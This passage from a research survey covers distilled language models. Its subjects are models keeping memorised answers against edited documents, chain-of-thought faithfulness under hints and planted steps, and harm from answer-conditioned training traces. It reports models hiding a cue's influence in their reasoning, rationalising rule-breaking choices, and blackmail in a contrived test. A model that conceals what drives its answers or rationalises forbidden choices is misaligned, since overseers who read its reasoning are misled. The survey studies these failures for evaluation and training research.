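A student can have low bypass and still do badly on edited papers. If it answers "Latvian" after the edit, it is wrong but hasn't kept the old answer.

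Bypass rates for two models have different denominators because each rate counts only the questions that model first got right. Suppose one student gets 40 of 100 questions right and keeps the old answer on 10 of them, while another gets 50 right and keeps the old answer on 12. The second student has the lower bypass rate, 24% against 25%, although it repeats more old answers.

Claim support precision is the share of the explanation's answer-relevant claims that the cited passages support. An automated evaluator labels one claim at a time without knowing which student wrote it. A true claim counts against the student if the paper doesn't support it, whereas the judge in the medical audit checked only whether a claim was false.

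### Better on the papers, worse on the edits

The table gives the QASPER results for the 4B student as percentages, averaged over three training runs for the main methods.

| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Claim support precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (base student) | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Correct answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Traces with answer filtering | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
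| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |

On-policy distillation raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the original papers and lowered it by 5.3 points on the edited ones. The paired difference is the change on edited papers minus the change on originals:

$$(39.2-44.5)-(52.4-49.0)=-5.3-3.4=-8.7.$$

The gap between the two accuracies grew from 4.5 to 13.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the paired difference runs from −12.4 to −5.1, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance in which papers were chosen.

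The changing denominator doesn't explain the rise in bypass either. If distillation had only added 3.4 points of newly correct answers, and the student had kept all of them after the edit, bypass would have risen to about 25%, well below the observed 35.8%.

Multiplying bypass by original accuracy gives the kept answers as a share of all questions. That share rose from about 9.8% to 18.8%, an increase of 8.9 points. Counterfactual accuracy fell by only 5.3 points, so other wrong answers on the edited papers must have fallen by about 3.6 points. The student apparently got better at answering questions, by about as much as its results on the original papers suggest, but on the edited papers the increase in kept answers outweighed this improvement.

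Ranking the four models by original accuracy reverses the order given by every other column. A developer who looked only at original accuracy would choose the student that follows the paper least. The paired difference was −1.9 points for training on answers alone and −4.6 for filtered traces. The effect therefore doesn't require imitating a teacher's reasoning, but both methods that imitated it made the effect larger.

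Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on PeerQA and with a 1.7B student. The figures are changes from the base student, in points.

| Dataset and student | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Paired difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| QASPER, 1.7B | +2.6 | −3.4 | −6.0 |
| QASPER, 4B | +3.4 | −5.3 | −8.7 |
| PeerQA, 1.7B | +2.9 | −4.5 | −7.4 |
| PeerQA, 4B | +2.1 | −2.6 | −4.7 |

The gap is in the same direction in all four cases. Student size has no consistent effect, since the larger student has the larger gap on QASPER but the smaller gap on PeerQA. PeerQA's exact figures deserve less weight because the dataset is small and not every question allows a clean edit.

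### Edits that should and shouldn't matter

The harm from distillation appears when an edit changes the right answer. When Xu and colleagues paraphrased the decisive passage without changing its meaning, the student's accuracy still rose from 48.7% to 51.9%, almost as much as on the original papers. The student also kept most of its gain when they inserted irrelevant paragraphs from another paper.

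The same pattern appears when the decisive passage is deleted, so that the correct response is that the paper doesn't contain enough information. The base student gave this response only 22.0% of the time, and the distilled student 14.4%. Both usually answered anyway, despite the prompt.

Claim support precision fell by 12.8 points. If this figure includes responses to edited papers, part of the fall may count bypass a second time, because a student that still justifies the old answer will make claims the new paper contradicts. Experts who labelled a separate set of claims found that the share with evidence errors rose from 28.5% to 38.3%. As in the medical audit, human reviewers also found an increase in errors, but a smaller one than the automated evaluator found.

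### Answers the student already favoured

Xu and colleagues gave the base student each question without the paper and measured how strongly it favoured the original answer. They then divided the questions into quarters by the strength of that preference.

| Preference for the original answer | Bypass, base student | Bypass after distillation | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weakest quarter | 12% | 17% | 5 points |
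| Second quarter | 16% | 24% | 8 points |
| Third quarter | 21% | 34% | 13 points |
| Strongest quarter | 29% | 49% | 20 points |

The increase is largest where the base student already leaned towards the answer, and this holds in relative terms too. The bypass rate grew by about two fifths in the weakest quarter and by more than two thirds in the strongest. (The four rates after distillation average 31%, below the overall 35.8%. Either the distilled student's correct answers came mostly from the upper quarters, or the quarters also include PeerQA questions.)

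This resembles the medical result, where the student mostly became better at choosing among answers it could already reach. Strengthening an existing preference helps on ordinary papers, because the preferred answer is often right, but it does harm when the paper supports a different answer. The link is only a correlation, though, and questions with strong preferences may differ in other ways, such as being about better-known papers.

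Models that haven't been distilled also keep old answers. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) ran an earlier version of this test by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. Like bypass, their measure covers only questions the model got right before the replacement. They divided the number of old answers by the total number of old and new answers. On questions from the training set, this ratio rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion.

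Newer models still have this problem. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer only from a passage and ignore their own beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted the model's beliefs than when the passage agreed with them. A distilled student's bypass rate therefore means little without the rate for its base student.

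A wrong answer after an edit is also not necessarily recalled from memory. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, all nine models tested lost 6.5 to 8.1 points of accuracy, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of each model's wrong answers repeated the original fact.

On the edited QASPER papers, by contrast, old answers made up at least 31% of the distilled student's errors and 18% of the base student's, by the shares calculated above. This is probably because Tighidet and colleagues left almost nothing familiar in the text, while a paper with one changed fact is still recognisable. Evaluators who want to catch remembered answers should keep their edits small and report bypass alongside counterfactual accuracy.

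### Why the old answer stayed

The test doesn't reveal how a student arrives at an answer. A student may give the original answer because it missed the edited sentence in a long paper and fell back on memory, or because it processed the sentence and treated it as a mistake. A new answer doesn't prove reasoning, because the student could have copied "Estonian" from a sentence that resembled the question.

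Xu and colleagues claim to measure how behaviour responds to evidence, and they don't treat the link with earlier preferences as identifying a mechanism inside the model. Claim support precision doesn't identify a mechanism either, since a paper can support every claim in a response even if none of those claims produced the answer. Testing whether the claims produced the answer would require changing the trace rather than the paper.

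Keeping the old answer was a failure here because the prompt instructed the student to rely on the paper. But if a document is false, a model that doesn't follow it might serve the reader better.

### Showing the teacher the decisive passage

Xu and colleagues next varied one feature of on-policy distillation at a time. The table shows percentages for the 4B student on QASPER.

| Version of on-policy distillation | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Claim support precision |
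|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Slowly changing teacher | 54.8 | 41.5 | 33.2 | 59.1 |
| Faster-changing teacher | 51.6 | 39.7 | 35.4 | 57.5 |
| Teacher told which paragraphs matter | 57.3 | 47.8 | 22.8 | 68.2 |
| Teacher shown the decisive passage | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 | 76.0 |
| Forward divergence | 50.7 | 43.1 | 28.8 | 63.2 |
| Forward divergence, softened probabilities | 48.9 | 45.7 | 24.5 | 66.4 |
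| Training on the 50% most uncertain tokens | 47.2 | 39.8 | 34.1 | 58.1 |
| Training on the 25% most uncertain tokens | 43.8 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 54.3 |

Showing the teacher the decisive passage helped far more than anything else. The distilled student never saw the extra text but still beat the base student on all four measures, including bypass. So on-policy distillation doesn't have to weaken a student's use of evidence.

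This version also shows why the paired difference is not enough on its own. Compared with the base student, accuracy rose by 11.6 points on the original papers and 8.1 on the edited ones, so the paired difference is −3.5. A negative value can therefore mean that a student improved on both kinds of paper, but less on the edited ones.

A plausible explanation is that the standard teacher sometimes misses the relevant passage in a long paper or answers from memory. Pointing it to the passage would then tie its scores more closely to the evidence. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the teacher keeps old answers, so it's hard to tell how much of this behavior the student inherited.

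Replacing the usual reverse divergence with forward divergence reduced bypass but eliminated much or all of the accuracy gain. With softened probabilities, the student scored 0.1 points below the base student on the original papers. Restricting training to uncertain tokens made accuracy on the original papers worse than with no training.

Giving the teacher more information doesn't always help. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *More Informed Teachers, Less Reliable Supervision*, gave supporting passages to a teacher that could already see the correct answer. On HotpotQA, the student's F1 score (here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 69.3 to 67.3. On two similar datasets, it fell by 2.7 points on one and rose by 0.1 on the other.

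Huang and colleagues' teacher, when given the passages, picked out the student's correct responses better than chance. But in 57.6% of the correct responses it picked, its scores for the words of the answer had a negative sum. A teacher can therefore pick out a good response without providing a useful signal about how to write it. The two studies don't contradict each other, since Huang and colleagues added passages to a teacher that already had the answer and didn't test students on edited documents. Still, the large gain on QASPER may not carry over to other tasks.

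### Training on pairs of papers

Xu and colleagues also propose training on edited papers as a remedy. If each training question comes with only one paper, a student that ignores the paper and memorises an answer for each question can match a student that reads it, so no score on those examples can distinguish the two. This proves that ordinary training data allow bypass, but not that bypass will occur. Training on answers alone increased bypass only slightly.

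With two papers that support different answers to the same question, a student that ignores the paper can get at most one of them right. The remedy, Evidence-Paired On-Policy Distillation (EP-OPD), trains on both papers and adds a loss for ranking their answers wrongly. Let $s(a\mid D)$ be the average log probability per token that the student gives to answer $a$ after reading paper $D$. If the original paper $D$ supports $a$ and the edited paper $D'$ supports $a'$, the added loss is

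$$\max\{0,\;m-s(a\mid D)+s(a'\mid D)\}+\max\{0,\;m-s(a'\mid D')+s(a\mid D')\}.$$

The margin $m$ is 0.2. Suppose that, after reading the Estonian version, the student gives "Finnish" a score of −0.6 and "Estonian" −0.9. The loss for that paper is $0.2+0.9-0.6=0.5$, and it would be zero only if "Estonian" scored at least 0.2 higher than "Finnish". A student that gives the same scores whichever paper it reads has a total loss of at least 0.4 for the pair.

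The next table compares EP-OPD with simpler ways of using the same pairs, again as percentages for the 4B student on QASPER.

| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Claim support precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard on-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| EP-OPD | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |
| On-policy distillation on both papers | 52.1 | 38.5 | 27.2 | 62.3 |
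| On-policy distillation on both papers, plus correct answers | 52.5 | 40.9 | 26.7 | 59.7 |
| Both papers, correct answers only | 50.5 | 42.0 | 25.3 | 63.8 |

EP-OPD regained 3.5 of the 5.3 lost points of counterfactual accuracy (66%) and kept 85% of the gain on the original papers. Across both datasets and student sizes, it recovered 54% to 66% of the loss and kept 80% to 85% of the gain. Bypass fell in every quarter of the preference table, with the largest drop, from 49% to 35%, in the strongest quarter.

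Paired training only partly fixes this, since the EP-OPD student still follows edited papers less well than the base student did. It mostly brings on-policy distillation back to the level of the older method, training on filtered traces, which gave 51.4% original and 42.3% counterfactual accuracy. The EP-OPD student is only slightly better than that.

Distillation on both papers without the added loss cut bypass by 8.6 points, but counterfactual accuracy fell slightly. The student stopped repeating many old answers but replaced them with other wrong ones. Training on the correct answers for both papers without a teacher came within 0.7 points of EP-OPD's counterfactual accuracy and had slightly lower bypass. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the student give different answers to different papers.

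The training and test edits came from the same procedure, so the student may have partly learned to handle that kind of edit. Longpre and colleagues report encouraging results. When they added altered passages to the training data, their measure of kept answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions whose answers also appeared in training. Accuracy on unaltered questions about news articles, which the model hadn't trained on, rose from 21.4% to 25.8%.

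EP-OPD also has a practical weakness. Xu and colleagues treat the teacher given the decisive passage as an idealised case because it uses labels that other methods don't have, but their procedure for making edited papers starts from the same labels. A developer who has them could instead give the teacher the passage, which produced 52.6% counterfactual accuracy, compared with 42.7% for EP-OPD, and higher accuracy on the original papers. Combining the two methods might do better still, but Xu and colleagues don't report trying it.

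## Testing whether the stated reasoning drives the answer

Editing a paper shows whether a student's answer depends on the evidence, but it doesn't test faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning the student wrote led to the answer. Researchers can't determine this directly from a model's internals, so they introduce an influence they control. They either put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's use of it appears in the trace, or edit the trace and check whether the later steps and the answer change.

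### Hints in the prompt

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) applies the hint test to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model first answers a question normally, then gets the same question with a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, an LLM judge reads the new trace and decides whether it attributes the switch to the cue, which requires more than repeating the professor's opinion.

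One question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview correctly answers Mississippian without the professor's cue but switches to Hohokam with it. A trace passes if the model admits that Mississippian seems to fit best but defers to the professor, and fails if the model just claims that the Hohokam built the mounds.

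DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of its switches, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. The table shows the percentage of switches each model attributed to the cue.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Professor's opinion | 59 | 47 | 68 | 13 |
| Black square marking an option | 25 | 17 | 35 | 3 |
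| Long argument for an option | 34 | 16 | 47 | 2 |
| Answer planted as the model's own | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

R1's faithfulness rates vary too much between cues to summarize in one number. Every model scored near zero when the user responded to its first answer with "Are you sure?"

Chua and Evans suspect that training with reward models makes traces less likely to mention a cue that influenced the answer. They had GPT-4o score responses as a reward model might, and it strongly preferred those that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that developers who use a judge to select tidy traces for distillation may be removing the ones that mention a cue.

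Chua and Evans found that models changed 1% to 5% of their answers for incidental reasons unrelated to the cue, while the cues typically changed 10% to 30%. Suppose 15 answers in 100 switch to the cued option, and three of those would have switched without the cue. A model that always acknowledged the cue's influence would then score only 80%, because the cue didn't influence those three answers.

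The test also over-represents questions on which the model was already unsure. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju et al., 2026) measured how hints change the answer probabilities of three families of open models. On average, a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested option, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a roughly constant amount, even when the prompt warned against trusting the source. A rise of 2 would take an option from 30% to 76%, but from 1% to only 7%. Most switches should therefore involve an option that already had a fairly high probability, and the model might sometimes have written the same argument without the hint.

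### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues had used in an earlier study. The share of switches in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. R1 scored 74.8%, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 39%. Young's hints were more explicit (one told the model to use a stolen answer key), which may explain part of the difference.

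The measured rate also depends on the grading method. Claude Sonnet 4 put the overall rate at 69.7%, while a combination of keyword rules and three other LLM judges put it at 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. The keyword rules accept any phrase like "the professor believes", whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. A trace can easily mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

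Some models change rank considerably between the two methods, although Young writes that the ranking is stable. Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh under Sonnet to first under the keyword method, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. Small differences between models in such a test therefore mean little.

Young also found keywords related to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, and interprets this gap as suppression. But the gap may instead arise because final answers are short and leave out most of what is in a trace. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will often not learn about the hint.

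### Distilled models and hints

Young lists none of the 12 models as distilled, and Chua and Evans tested R1 but not its students. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) fill part of this gap in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* by testing three R1-Distill students. One cue was a professor's opinion, and the other, less obvious one was an answer key in a block of metadata. The table gives the percentage of answer switches that the trace attributed to the cue, adjusted for switches expected by chance. CSQA stands for CommonsenseQA.

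| Model | Professor, CSQA | Professor, GPQA | Metadata, CSQA | Metadata, GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-8B-Instruct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42 | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34 | 51 | 7 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33 | 43 | 41 | 17 |
| QwQ-32B | 42 | 41 | 72 | 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 42 | 68 | 44 |

With the professor cue, the distilled models did about as well as QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which learned to reason through RL. With the metadata cue, the reasoning of the two smaller distilled models almost never mentioned using the answer key. On GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 46% with the professor cue and 0% with the metadata cue.

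The instruction-tuned models rarely acknowledged either cue. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct comes from the same pretrained model as the 32B student, so distillation probably made acknowledgment more common. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test R1, so it's unclear whether the students match their teacher. Chua and Evans found a rate of 59% for R1, which is higher than any student's score here, but they used different questions and a different judge.

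Lewis-Lim and colleagues also truncated each trace after every step and measured the probability of the eventual answer, much as Jiang and colleagues did with the medical student model. Distilled models changed the answer they gave before reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for those trained by RL. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models rely heavily on their traces.

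The 65% figure probably overstates this reliance. Without a trace, the 32B student got only 19% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, about chance for five options, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 87%. The student probably had the knowledge to answer many of the questions but failed to give the answers when it had to respond at once. A model that starts with a random guess among five options will change about 80% of its answers, however it arrives at the final ones. On a reading-comprehension test where the same student scored 86% without a trace, writing one did not improve its score.

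A trace can help produce an answer while omitting an important reason for it, or include the real reason while having little effect on the answer. In the two smaller students, the probability of the cued answer often rose over the course of a trace that never mentioned the cue. In QwQ-32B, that probability tended to be high from the start, even when the trace explicitly cited the cue as a reason for the answer.

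### Planting false steps and conclusions

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) edited the traces directly. They call the trace a thinking draft, to distinguish it from the explanation and final answer that follow. They tested four R1-Distill students, QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1. Skywork-OR1 is the 32B R1-Distill student after further RL, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what the further RL changed.

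The tests used 198 questions from GPQA and 88 questions on general facts from MMLU. In the main comparison, every model continued drafts written by R1 and Qwen3-32B. The team also repeated the tests with each model's own drafts.

They measure intra-draft faithfulness by checking whether a planted step affects the draft's conclusion as it should. For example, if a draft is heading for option A, the planted step might list the options with their labels shifted, so that the text of A now appears under B. A model that uses the shifted list should conclude B, while one that corrects it should stay with A. In other cases, the planted step adds an error to the option the model had chosen, and a model that does not correct the error should choose a different option.

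An LLM judge decides whether the model corrected the step or followed it. If $c$ is the original conclusion, $c'$ the new one and $\phi(c)$ the conclusion that the planted step implies, the score is

$$\delta=\begin{cases}\mathbf{1}[c'=c] & \text{if the model corrected the step,}\\ \mathbf{1}[c'=\phi(c)] & \text{if the model followed it.}\end{cases}$$

Draft-to-answer faithfulness is the extent to which the model's final answer depends on its draft. The team changed the draft's conclusion by adding either a bare statement that another option was correct or a plausible argument for that option written by GPT-4o-mini, then let the model answer. Consistency is the share of final answers that match the new conclusion. Reliance is the share that stay the same whether the model first writes an explanation or has to answer immediately.

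The table shows average percentages on the shared drafts.

| Model | Intra-draft, GPQA | Intra-draft, MMLU | Consistency, GPQA | Consistency, MMLU | Reliance, GPQA | Reliance, MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.5 | 57.2 | 39.7 | 78.3 | 48.7 | 80.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.1 | 49.2 | 43.5 | 57.3 | 68.2 | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 55.0 | 64.8 | 46.4 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 93.1 |
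| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.8 | 68.0 | 40.8 | 81.8 | 67.1 | 94.5 |
| OR1 (32B student after RL) | 55.9 | 68.2 | 29.9 | 49.6 | 66.8 | 78.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1 | 65.6 | 19.5 | 13.4 | 83.8 | 85.6 |

Within the draft, model size affected scores more than RL did, and OR1 scored almost the same as the 32B student it came from. Wording also mattered, with the 32B student scoring 62.9% on GPQA when Xiong and colleagues presented the shifted labels as a change of mind and 46.4% when they presented them as ordinary reasoning.

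Training with RL made models clearly less likely to give the answer their draft ended on. OR1, which was trained with RL, had a consistency 11 points lower than the distilled 32B student's on GPQA and 32 points lower on MMLU. QwQ-32B, also trained with RL, scored lower still. The order was the same when the three models used their own drafts.

But low consistency doesn't necessarily mean that a model disregards its reasoning. A bare statement at the end of a draft contradicts all the reasoning before it, so a model that answers based on that reasoning arguably follows the draft better than one that goes by the last line. When the three 32B models could explain before answering, they each followed bare statements on GPQA only 15% to 17% of the time.

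When given a plausible argument for the new conclusion, the distilled student followed that conclusion 42.8% of the time, compared with 28.1% for OR1 and 21.5% for QwQ-32B. Most of the original conclusions were presumably right, so most of these arguments supported wrong options. The models trained by RL may have been better at recognizing flaws in those arguments.

The reliance score has a misleading name, because a model that always ignored the draft and answered from the question alone would score 100%. On GPQA, QwQ-32B has the highest reliance score and the lowest consistency, so it usually gave the same answer with and without an explanation, but that answer rarely matched the edited draft's conclusion.

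The explanation after the draft can also change the result. On GPQA, the 7B student followed a bare statement 76.8% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but only 23.1% when it explained first. Anyone monitoring such a model needs to read the explanation as well as the trace.

### Recovering from an inserted error

When a model reaches the right answer despite a planted error, it may have checked its work or ignored the trace. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, show that these two explanations can be hard to tell apart. They gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to grade-school maths problems, sometimes with an arithmetic error. None of the models was an R1-Distill student.

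In one problem, the given steps give 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o-mini halves the 54 and answers 27 instead of 28. In another, the steps give 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash calls this a typo and uses 33. Mistral Large writes that it will review the partial solution, also gets 33 and never mentions the 89. It may have detected the error, but a model that started again could have written much the same text.

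Arithmetic errors in the written steps reduced Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 95% to 39%, and GPT-5.2's only from 99% to 92%. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal count the smaller drop as greater robustness, which is reasonable if the goal is correct answers. For testing faithfulness, though, Gemma's drop is clearer evidence that the written steps affected the answer, because GPT-5.2 could have corrected the steps or solved the problem without them.

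von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited models' own traces, including those of several R1-Distill students. They began with 600 competition maths problems that every model could solve. At five points in each trace, they made one of seven edits, such as adding a false mathematical claim or a random paragraph from Wikipedia, and then sampled eight continuations. In most settings, the majority of continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. The 1.5B student was the weakest.

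Some of these recoveries look like real checking. After a false claim about multiplying by nine, the 14B student wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the conditions in the problem. Normally, about 15% of sentences in a trace express doubt, and this share rose sharply after most edits. But the same student wrote "Wait" after a correct step that another model had written, and after a passage about slavery. An expression of doubt therefore shows that the model reacted to something out of place, but does not show that it checked whether the step was true.

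Another experiment suggests that recovery depends mostly on the model that continues the trace. After an edit, QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when continuing traces started by the 1.5B student, and on 99.3% when continuing its own. The 1.5B student recovered on only 67.1% when continuing traces started by QwQ-32B, and on 65.3% when continuing its own.

Paraphrasing the trace while keeping its meaning was the most consistently harmful edit. It cut expressions of doubt by more than half, shortened the R1-Distill students' traces by an average of 35% to 62%, and lowered accuracy. The trace clearly affected the answer here, through its style rather than the claims in its steps.

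An evaluator could reduce the ambiguity by first checking whether the model can answer without a trace. If it can, its recovery from an error is weak evidence about whether it uses the trace. A model that recovers but can't answer without a trace must have repaired the reasoning or redone it in writing.

### Students of a rationalising teacher

Fine-tuning on traces may also pass on a habit of rationalising. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment with a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. Students trained on its traces and answers learned to rationalise too, including when they broke a rule that required the safe option. The experiment compared them with students that learned from the original Qwen3.5-9B.

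The habit of rationalising could transfer even from dilemmas where both options were allowed, so filtering out forbidden answers would have removed nothing. The post reports the same effect in Gemma 4 12B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This is a small forum study with a teacher model built for the purpose, so it shows that rationalising can spread through distillation but not how often it does in practice.

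Other habits have survived filtering. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal update by Google DeepMind researchers, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two unwanted behaviours, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher that wrote the training responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the behaviours, but dropping the prompts did not.

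### Faithful traces and true ones

A trace can be faithful without being correct, and vice versa, so a hint test and a step-level audit can't replace each other. When GPT-4o-mini halves 54 and answers 27, its written steps seem to have produced the answer, but they contain an arithmetic error. Now suppose the professor had suggested Mississippian, and a model switched to it because of the hint. If the trace then described mound building accurately without mentioning the professor, it would be unfaithful, but a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it.

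A good result on either kind of test also supports only a narrow conclusion. A trace that acknowledges a professor's influence may still omit other influences, and a model may respond to a planted step differently than to its own steps. Probes of a model's internal activations may help detect omissions. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that such probes can identify rationalisation caused by a hint even when the trace gives little sign of it.

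The most obvious missing experiment for distilled models is to run the same hints and edits on R1, one of its students and that student's base model. This would show how much the teacher contributed to the faithfulness of the student's stated reasoning, which none of these studies can establish.

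## Training on traces written toward a known answer

When a teacher can't solve a training question, developers sometimes show it the correct answer and ask for a trace that leads there. This gives them training data for hard questions, and the traces pass answer filtering because the teacher was given the answer. The medical study used such hints for 4.3% of its traces. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* that training on maths traces written this way can badly harm a student's performance, even when every trace ends in the right answer.

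### Two sets of correct traces

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was both teacher and student. It wrote traces for the same maths problems under two prompts. The blind prompt contained only the problem, while the hinted prompt also contained the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. Lee and colleagues kept 935 problems for which both prompts had produced a correct trace. They then trained one copy of the model on the blind traces and another on the hinted ones, with the same settings. The table shows percentages of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

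| Test | Blind traces | Hinted traces | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| University science (Minerva) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| Olympiad problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training, so training on its own blind traces barely changed its score. Nearly all of the 16.2-point gap is due to the hinted traces lowering the score. There was no gap on the easiest of the test's five levels, but the gap was about 20 points on the two hardest. The AIME test has only 60 questions, but the hinted student scored at least 26.7 points (16 questions) lower in every run.

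The student trained on these traces is less accurate partly because it fails to finish more often than the blind student. In one run, it gave no usable answer on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind student. On the problems that both students finished, it was still 9.5 points less accurate.

Checking the steps of the training traces might not reveal the problem. For the competition question whose answer is 12, a hinted trace could start by proposing $n=12$, show that $12^4+289=145^2$ and conclude that 12 fits. Every step is correct, but a student that doesn't know the answer can't start that way.

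The hinted traces were also shorter, with a median of about 18,200 characters against 24,700 for the blind traces. To test whether length caused the drop in score, Lee and colleagues cut the blind traces to the length of their hinted counterparts, kept the correct answers at the end and trained another student. It scored 95.0%, so length doesn't explain the drop. The shortened traces did no visible harm, and deliberately wrong traces sometimes did little harm in the question-answering experiments, so students seem to tolerate some kinds of bad trace far better than others.

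### The request to argue toward the answer

The hinted prompt contains both the answer and an instruction to write an argument that reaches it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer in the prompt and changing only the instruction.

| Prompt used to write the traces | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---:|
| Answer not shown | 95.1% |
| Answer shown, with a request to reason toward it | 78.9% |
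| Answer shown, with a request to derive it first and state it only at the end | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, neutral "final-check" prompt | 93.7% |
| Answer shown, neutral "out-of-band" prompt | 94.3% |

Most of the harm comes from the request to argue toward the answer, since the neutral prompts still showed the answer but avoided at least nine tenths of the loss. The remaining loss, from seeing the answer, may be about two points rather than one. The two-point estimate uses a baseline of 96.2%, which blind traces scored in a single run under the same memory-saving setup as the students in the last two rows.

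A developer who has to show the teacher the answer can therefore limit the damage with little effort by rewording the prompt. Leaving the answer out is safer, but the training set then loses the problems that the teacher can't solve alone.

### The answer-first rate

Hinted traces tend to state the answer early, and Lee and colleagues turned this into a measure. Let $\text{pos}(c)$ be the point in trace $c$ where the correct answer first appears, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The answer-first rate (AFR) of a set of traces $C$ is the share in which the answer appears within the first fifth:

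$$\text{AFR}(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}[\text{pos}(c)<0.2].$$

Suppose the answer is 12 and a trace is 10,000 characters long. If "12" first appears at character 500, its position is 0.05 and the trace counts as answer-first, but if it first appears at character 6,000, its position is 0.6 and the trace doesn't count. Five traces with positions 0.05, 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 have an answer-first rate of 40%, because only the first two count.

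The rate for Qwen3-8B was 47.4% with hints and 26.6% without. The model couldn't have known the answers without hints, so the 26.6% is presumably because a number like 12 often turns up early for some other reason. A single rate therefore means little, and it is more useful to measure the difference between a model's rates with and without hints on the same problems, which is 20.8 points here.

The pattern carried over to the trained student. On MATH-500, where it was given no answers, the hinted student stated its final answer early in 48.7% of its traces, compared with 36.5% for the blind student. The hinted student's rate was 74.2% in traces that ended with a wrong answer and 44.7% in those that ended with a right one. This suggests that it learned to state an answer before working one out. When the early answer is a guess, the rest of the trace may go into justifying it.

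### Predicting the loss before training

A developer can measure the difference before training any student, because doing so requires only the answers to the training problems and a sample of traces written under each prompt. Lee and colleagues compared the difference with the eventual loss on MATH-500 for eight models, each trained on its own traces.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Accuracy, blind traces | Accuracy, hinted traces | Loss | Predicted loss |
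|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
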